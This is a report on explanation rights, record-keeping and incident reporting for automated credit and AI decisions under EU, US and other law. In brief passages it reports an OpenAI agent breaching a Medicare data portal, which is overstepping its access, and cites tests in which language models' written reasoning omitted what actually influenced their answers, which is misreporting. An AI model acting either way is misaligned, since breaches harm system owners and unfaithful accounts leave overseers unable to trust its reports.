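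- a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after

The list of scores was meant to let CK check the rest, for example by seeing whether people with the same values got the same score. This is a modest reproducibility test, because it compares existing results without running the model again. But the list would have contained other people's data, and the bureau regarded its method as secret, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how far the right went.

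### The Court's answer

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the CJEU held that this is a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in the person's own case. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain concisely and in plain language the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can understand which of their data it used.

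This ruling largely settled an academic dispute. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions, because it mentions one only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding on its own. The Court used that recital to interpret Article 15, which does bind companies.

Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The Court therefore wanted more explanation and less mathematics than the expert did. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

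Under the toy credit formula, the bank could probably comply with a short letter: "We used two facts about you. Your debt is half your yearly income, and you missed one payment last year. These gave you a 10% risk of default, and we refuse anyone above 8%. Without the missed payment your risk would have been under 5%, and we would have offered you the loan." The applicant would see at once that somebody had recorded a stranger's missed payment in her file.

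The word "actually" resolves the mismatch in CK's case. If the bureau had sent the operator a profile that CK never saw, she could obtain it under her general right to a copy of her personal data. If the bureau's calculations had produced two different results, it had to explain why.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much an affected person such as CK may see. The Court held that an Austrian law generally denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case.

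In Bovens's terms, the affected person receives the account and a forum can verify it. This arrangement seems a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### When is a decision automated?

The right to an explanation belongs to a wider set of rules in Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the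 explanation is to let her use these rights, since she can hardly contest a decision whose reasons she doesn't understand.

The bank could argue that the decision wasn't based "solely" on automated processing because its credit officer made it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, made a similar argument in a case the Court decided in December 2023. It said that it only calculated scores, and that the lenders who bought them made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the lender would have to explain a score it didn't understand, and the bureau, which knew the logic, would owe no explanation.

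SCHUFA concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so it does not directly cover an officer who works for the bank that runs the model. But Europe's data protection authorities had already warned in guidelines that token human involvement doesn't count. An officer who has thirty seconds per file and almost always follows the score probably provides only token involvement. If the officer reads the bank statements, talks to the applicant and sometimes overrules the model, the involvement is more than token, and the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply.

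### Later rulings and a pending reform

Courts and authorities have mostly widened the right since then. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit bureau KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny a consumer energy services. A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%.

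Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held on 11 June 2026 that general economic statistics, which may be the same for many people, don't become one person's data just because a credit bureau used them to calculate his score. A man had asked a bureau for the statistical criteria it used to calculate his score, arguing that they were his personal data because they were linked to his age and where he lived. A lower court agreed and gave the bureau four weeks to hand them over. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision, though it accepted that the score itself is personal data.

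As PPC Land points out, the ruling concerns only the right to a copy of one's own data. The court left open whether Article 15(1)(h) requires a bureau to disclose the same statistics as part of an explanation. Suppose a bureau marks the loan applicant down because people of her age in her district often default. Under the Austrian ruling, she can't demand the district's default rate as her own data. But the bureau probably couldn't describe the procedure it actually applied without at least telling her that her age and district counted against her.

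In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would narrow the definition of personal data, which could reduce what people can ask to see. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. Finally, it would let companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A bank might use this provision to refuse an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit.

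The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament, which also has to agree, had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For now, the GDPR's existing text and the judgment in CK's case apply.

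### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't need to prove the harm before requesting an explanation.

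The deployer owes the explanation, so in the example the applicant would write to the bank, not the software company. The bank has to explain clearly to her the AI system's role in its procedure and the main elements of its decision. It could answer much of this from its own records: the score, the 8% limit, whether the officer was allowed to overrule the model, and what else the officer considered. The bank may need the software company's help to explain which facts produced the score.

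Article 86's right to an explanation covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, but not the safety systems of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant it. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. But BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that courts should interpret the two rights in the same way, since they share a purpose and much of their wording.

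| How the bank decides | Explanation under the GDPR? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses everyone above 8% | Yes | Not needed |
| An officer signs each refusal but nearly always follows the score | Probably | Only if the GDPR doesn't apply |
| An officer weighs the score against other evidence | Probably not | Yes, once the right applies |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Under the timetable as amended in 2026, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. However, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems, apply to credit scoring only from December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise concludes that the general date stands and that the amendment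 delays only particular duties and types of system. On that reading, the applicant can already ask the bank for an explanation.

The bank could reply that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment didn't postpone. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text doesn't settle which is correct.

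A transitional rule may cause the applicant more trouble. The amended Article 111(2), published on EUR-Lex, covers high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed sections start to apply. The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the rule as a grace period, but read literally, a private bank that keeps using today's model without redesigning it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

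Even if the applicant already has a right to an explanation under Article 86, she may not know that the bank used a high-risk system. The Act will require deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist a decision about them, but that duty is in the postponed Section 3. The Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* in June 2026, these could be final by the end of the year. Until somebody settles the matter, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR if the bank's decision was automated enough for it to apply.

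BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 to go well beyond the text. It argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of real human oversight, because the right to complain to a regulator is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they refuse. Its point about complaints is fair, but Article 86 requires an explanation of "the main elements of the decision", which doesn't naturally cover an admission that the deployer broke the law. A bank that has neglected oversight is also unlikely to admit this to a customer.

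### American reasons for refusal

American law on credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

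The reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether hers was too long or too short. The bank could write "debt" and "missed payment" without mentioning its 8% limit. This is less than European law requires.

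Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can also choose the main reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. This choice of baseline, which also affects SHAP, can change which reasons the lender gives.

In the toy formula, a higher score means a higher risk. The earlier SHAP example compared the applicant with the average of all applicants, and her missed payment raised her score more than her debt did, so it was the main reason. Suppose the bank instead compares her with people who only just got a loan, whose debts average 35% of income and who have one missed payment on average. Her debt then adds 0.3 points to her score and the missed payment adds nothing. A bank that used this comparison could give her debt as the only reason, and she would not learn from the notice that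 her file contained a mistake.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. If the bank relied on a credit bureau's report, it must tell her which bureau supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. She would then find the stranger's missed payment even if the bank never mentioned it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars about complex algorithms. In 2022 it warned that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that a lender may use after-the-fact approximations to explain a model only if it can validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the closest item on a standard form when the real reason was something else, such as what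 the applicant had been buying.

The bureau has since retreated from much of its guidance and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025, though apparently not the two circulars on algorithms. Withdrawing them would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars only set out how the bureau interprets it. But if the bureau has lost interest in the subject, it may do little to enforce the duty.

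State laws also require explanations for decisions other than credit. California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human's judgment about matters such as housing, jobs or healthcare. If a person asks, the business must explain the technology's logic well enough for her to understand how it processed her information, and must tell her how the business used the output. The business doesn't have to disclose trade secrets. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal privacy rules, so the regulations will probably help a job applicant more than a borrower.

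Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the AI system contributed, and what data it used. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189. Under the new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a company that uses automated technology in an adverse decision will have to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person affected will be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision.

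### Which technical explanations would be good enough?

A bank can meet the European standard most easily with a formula that people can read, as long as it also explains the formula in words. Rudin's argument for interpretable models therefore has some legal support, though no court has required banks to use such models.

If the model is complicated, the bank can change facts in the applicant's file, run the model again and report which changes would have altered the decision. The CJEU suggested this kind of information, and an authority with access to the model can repeat the test. A bank can pick a convenient counterfactual, such as offering the applicant only the one about her debt. But because the bank must also make clear which of her data it used, she would still learn about the missed payment.

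Attributions are a riskier choice. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the applicant, but the bank did not use that formula to decide her case. SHAP can produce the same attributions for two clearly different rules. Either method might help the bank decide which facts to mention, but neither alone would tell the applicant whether a different fact would have changed the result.

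A language model's written reasoning is the hardest explanation to defend as an account of what the model did, since the models in the hint tests usually left out what had influenced their answers. A bank might be tempted to copy this reasoning into its refusals because it already reads like a letter to the applicant, but the bank might then be sending false explanations in good faith. It would do better to test the effect of each fact over many runs. If the model recommends refusal in 77% of runs on the same file, an honest account of the procedure should arguably include the role of chance. No court appears to have decided this yet.

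This testing requires the version of the model that made the decision. If the applicant writes to the bank six months later and the provider has retired that version, the bank can only explain what a different model would do with her file. The right to an explanation therefore gives banks a reason to care about reproducibility, although neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires anyone to re-run a model. The bank could avoid the problem by generating the explanation on the day of the decision and keeping it.

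### Are these rights worth having?

Some scholars doubt that explanations help the people who receive them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) warned of a "transparency fallacy", arguing that most people lack the time and expertise to use information about an algorithm, and that an explanation doesn't by itself put anything right. They preferred measures that improve systems before anyone gets hurt, and scrutiny by well-resourced bodies. CK's case supports their view, because few people would have persisted as she did. Years after persuading a regulator and a court that she was right, she was still litigating about a €10 phone contract.

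Bordt and colleagues object that a company expecting a dispute will choose the explanation that suits it. The word "actually" in the Court's test rules out false explanations but leaves the company considerable freedom to choose among true ones.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski defends explanation rights because they help people use their other rights. In a passage that BEUC quotes from *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), she argues that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors a company used. Without this information, those other rights can be worthless in practice.

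Her argument is strongest for errors. The loan applicant knows better than anyone whether she missed a payment, and the bank can mention a missed payment in its letter at almost no cost. The argument is weaker for discrimination, because one person's explanation doesn't reveal how the bank treated everyone else. A refusal letter can accurately mention only her debt and her postcode, even if the model turns down far more people from one ethnic group than from another. To discover that, somebody has to compare many applicants' results, which is closer to what the expert in Vienna wanted CK to be able to do.

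## What must AI providers record, document and report?

Comparing how a bank treated thousands of applicants requires records of the results, and replaying a single decision requires even more records. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules about what to keep. For high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, it requires documentation at each stage, from the system's design to a report to the authorities if the system causes serious harm. Most of these requirements are not yet in force, and even a complete set of the required records might not be enough to replay the decision to refuse the loan applicant.

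### From the design to the output

Article 11 requires a provider to write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin of the training data. The provider must also include test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A dated and signed report shows what the software company knew about its system's error rate and when, which would help a court decide whether a wrongful refusal was foreseeable.

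The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets smaller companies write less by using a simplified form. This option now extends to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The software company in the example might well qualify.

Once the system is running, the evidence comes from logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to let the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include helping an affected person contest a decision.

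Article 12 also doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. A provider could log the applicant's data and score as part of the relevant events, and probably should, but the Act doesn't expressly require it.

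Under Article 13, a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". In practice, the software company must give the bank instructions for use that cover how accurate the model is, what could make it less accurate and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a model without such features can still comply.

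Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring reproducibility, but it covers overall performance rather than individual answers. Nothing in the Act requires a provider to be able to produce the same output twice. A language model that assesses 90% of applicants correctly every month performs consistently, even if it would refuse a particular applicant on Monday and approve her on Tuesday.

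If the software company builds its credit system on a language model from another developer, that developer holds much of the evidence. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Such an agreement could require the developer to announce changes to the model, which would have helped Facchini interpret the altered pattern of bias.

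### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. Providers can delete logs much sooner, but must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, "of at least six months", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change how long logs must be kept.

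Both duties cover only logs the company itself controls. If the software company runs the credit model on its own servers, the bank may have no logs to keep. If the software company rents a language model from its developer, the developer may hold the record of which version produced the output and with what settings. The developer is not the provider of the credit system, so Article 19 doesn't bind it.

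Under a special rule, banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them, which may mean keeping them longer. The Act doesn't specify how much longer, so the applicant's chances depend partly on her country's banking rules.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

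The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

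A reasonable likelihood is probably a lower standard than a civil court would require. If there were a 35% chance that an error in her file caused the refusal, the applicant would probably lose her lawsuit, but a provider could hardly call that chance negligible.

Article 73 also protects the evidence by requiring the provider, which has to investigate, to inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would matter in a case like Anthropic's routing fault, where re-running the system after the repair would not have reproduced the fault.

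One wrongful refusal would probably not count as a serious incident. The stranger's missed payment was a mistake in the bank's data, and the model processed it correctly. A credit model that unlawfully turned away people from one ethnic group would be a much clearer case of a serious incident. Many cases fall between these two, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that the threshold would be hard to assess uniformly. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in autumn 2025 but had not published a final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

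### What applies in December 2026?

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Documentation and incident reports for general-purpose models | Since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | Since 2 August 2026 on paper |
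| Documentation, logs, instructions, accuracy and retention for listed uses such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

It is unclear whether the Article 73 reporting duty in the second row applies yet, because the amendment did not postpone that article but did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The right to an explanation in Article 86 raises the same question. The amendment also postponed the bank's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. So even if the software company already has to report, nobody is yet obliged under the Act to tell it what happened at the bank.

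The grace period for existing systems lasts until their design changes significantly, so some could remain exempt for much longer. The law firm Cooley explains that it covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. If the software company sells one copy of its credit model before December 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged model to new banks without meeting the logging rules.

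The grace period also gives providers a reason to avoid improving old models in ways that count as a significant change. It is unclear whether retraining the same formula on new loans would count.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are already in force, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 53 requires developers to document the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than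 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. Unlike Article 73, it sets no deadline in days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies can choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to fill in a standard form about each model and to keep every version of it for ten years after the model's release. They also accept deadlines for initial incident reports:

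- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but according to the introduction to Regulation 2026/1744, signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

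The Code and Articles 53 and 55 call for documents that describe the model as a whole. They do not require a developer to log its model's outputs to each customer. If the bank's supplier rents a language model that recommends refusing the applicant, the logging duty will fall on the supplier, because it provides the high-risk system.

### The logging standards

The Act doesn't list what a credit system should log, so engineers need technical standards for that detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally accepted, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

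Two logging standards are under development. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, provides a general model of how AI systems should record events, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, applies that model to the Act. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached public comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard, six months before the logging duty begins for credit systems. Any further delay would leave providers little time to use it.

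The European draft may not settle what belongs in a credit log either. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to use risk management to identify which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions must contain. It also has separate provisions for remote biometric identification. This approach suits a standard that has to cover every sector, but two providers of credit models could assess the risks differently and keep different records.

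EN 18286, a quality management standard, is further along. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists it as not yet harmonised. It covers how a company organises its compliance, so an investigator won't learn from it what the model did.

### The refused loan, one year later

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant on 1 March 2028, using a model new enough for all the rules to apply. She complains on 1 March 2029. The required records would be much more useful for answering some questions than others.

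| What an investigator wants to know | Required record | Is it still there? |
|---|---|---|
| How did the provider build and test the model? | Technical documentation | Yes |
| What data did the model receive, and what score did it return? | Logs, if the provider treated these as relevant events | Only if the bank had to keep them for more than six months, or chose to |
| Which version produced the score? | Not expressly required in the log | Perhaps |
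| Why did the officer follow the score? | No log required | Only if the bank's own file shows it |
| What were the model's parameters? | No duty to keep a copy | Only if the provider kept them |

If the data and score still exist, the investigator will probably find the stranger's missed payment without a replay. If the score came from a simple formula and the documentation includes the coefficients, she can recalculate it by hand. Replaying a language model's output would also require the prompts, the sampling settings and a working copy of the same version, and the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to keep these together. She might manage a statistical replay if the developer still offered that version.

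If the bank kept the logs only for the six-month minimum, it could have deleted them on 1 September 2028. For most ordinary damages claims in Germany, the limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim. The applicant could therefore sue until 31 December 2031, more than three years after the logs were deleted. The technical documentation would still exist, but it would describe the model in general and contain no information about her file.

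She can reduce this risk by acting early. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people who need their data for a legal claim demand that a company keep it, but restrict its use, when the company no longer needs it. This helps only if she suspects a mistake within six months.

### The Medicare breach

Incident reports have a different purpose from logs. The Commission's page on the draft guidance lists the European Commission's aims for Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Without prompt reporting, a government can remain unaware of an incident for months, as happened in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age. The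 prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not respond to the breach. They had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used, check whether anyone else had found it, or save the portal's own access records from routine deletion. The small amount of harm doesn't justify the delay, because the government had to investigate to know the harm was small.

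The laws described here probably would not have prevented the delay. The EU's definition of a serious incident probably doesn't cover a minor breach of an Australian database. The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is more relevant, but signatories report to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the portal's owner. A rule designed for this case would require the developer to notify the victim directly, much as privacy laws often require companies to tell customers about a leak.

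Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This works only if the deployer notices the incident. When an agent gets into somebody else's system, the developer's monitoring may be the only source of information about it.

### Rules outside the EU

In 2011, American bank regulators asked banks to document their models in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked and what its limits were. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so fast. Large banks therefore have guidance for credit formulas that anyone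 could recalculate, but not for language models, whose answers are much harder to reproduce. Banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to both.

The rules on individual loans are firmer. Regulation B, which entitles rejected applicants to reasons for the decision, also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the outcome. That is more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs, but less than the five years borrowers have to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

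California and New York have laws about the most powerful models rather than about decisions on individuals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

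New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to the applicant because it counts loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies must keep documents showing what they did to make high-impact systems safe and reliable. They must also have a plan for explaining results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

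Australia's standard for government agencies is unusual in mentioning reproducibility. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, agencies must "provide end-to-end auditability", which may include recording the system's version, who changed it and why. They must also check their models continually, which should include tracking experiments "to ensure reproducibility". The standard describes this as getting similar performance from the same dataset, so an agency could meet it with a model that gave a particular citizen a different answer every time. The standard also wouldn't have applied to OpenAI in the Medicare case, since it covers agencies' own AI systems.

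### Are the records worth keeping?

Companies object to the cost. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, roughly 4% of its price. But a supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, which could be prohibitive for a small company. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mostly provided more time.

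Most of this expense is for labor, and storage is cheap by comparison. If each loan file and the model's answer take up 50 kilobytes together, a million of them take up 50 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which costs a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Someone would also have to preserve the software and hardware needed to run it. Still, keeping credit logs longer would help applicants a great deal and would probably add little to the bank's costs.

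Privacy is a more serious objection, because a log that can prove what output a user received also contains what the user wrote. Records kept for one purpose can also easily end up being used for another. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order was part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times, and the users had nothing to do with the dispute. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

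The GDPR also limits record-keeping, since it forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Its conflict with the AI Act is limited, because the Act's logging duty covers listed uses such as credit and hiring, not ordinary chats, and a bank already holds the applicant's file. The bank can encrypt the log, limit who may open it, and delete it when the period for claims ends. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the log on the day of the decision, which would reveal any later alteration without exposing the contents. The bank would still need to store the log, because it can't be recovered from the commitment.

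Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep no records. The technical documentation goes to the authorities rather than the public, and the Act requires the authorities to keep it confidential. The Code's standard form also separates what a developer must give its customers from what only the authorities may request. Developers may worry about leaks, but regulators should address that risk by improving their own security.

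Critics can also say that a company may produce all the right documents and learn nothing from them. An article published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence would name the reviewer, state what she may decide and when she should intervene, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the loan refusal, this evidence might show how often the credit officer had overruled the model that month. If she had done so in none of 2,000 cases, the chart would be weak evidence of oversight.

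Documentation also can't explain what nobody understands. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. A description of a large language model's "general logic" could fill a hundred pages without explaining a single refusal. The most useful records for the applicant are therefore simple, such as the data the model received, the score it returned and the date.

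Even good records help only if the right people see them. Fujitsu kept records of faults in Horizon while courts convicted sub-postmasters based on Horizon's figures.

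## Who may inspect the evidence, and who loses when it is missing?

The loan applicant can ask the bank for an explanation, but she can't ask the software company for its test results or training data. A regulator can, and under the EU's AI Act it can also check whether the company's documents are true. When the evidence has disappeared or never existed, the applicant normally loses, because whoever makes a claim has to prove it. Some laws now move that burden to the company.

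### What a national authority can demand

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority that gives its reasons can require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over everything needed to show that the system complies. The provider must also give the authority access to any automatic logs the provider controls. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if appropriate. For a bank's credit model, the authority will normally be the country's financial supervisor.

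Source code is harder to get. The authority can access it only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and only after it has exhausted the tests it can do with the data and documents or found them insufficient. This order makes sense for ordinary software, but a neural network's code may be a few hundred lines that reveal little about how it treats applicants, because what the network learned is in its weights. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, so a provider could dispute whether it has to hand them over.

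The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities acquire products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. A supervisor could rent the credit model as an ordinary customer and compare its outputs with those the company gives to inspectors. This would help detect a provider that runs its best model only when it knows an auditor is watching.

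A provider that gives an authority false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. Article 21 doesn't apply to credit systems until December 2027. The July amendment didn't postpone Article 74, but until December 2027 the provider has no duty to write the documents an authority would want to inspect.

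### The first requests from Brussels

For general-purpose models, the European Commission has these powers itself. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with independent experts if needed. The Commission can demand access for these evaluations through an API or other technical means, including source code.

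The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

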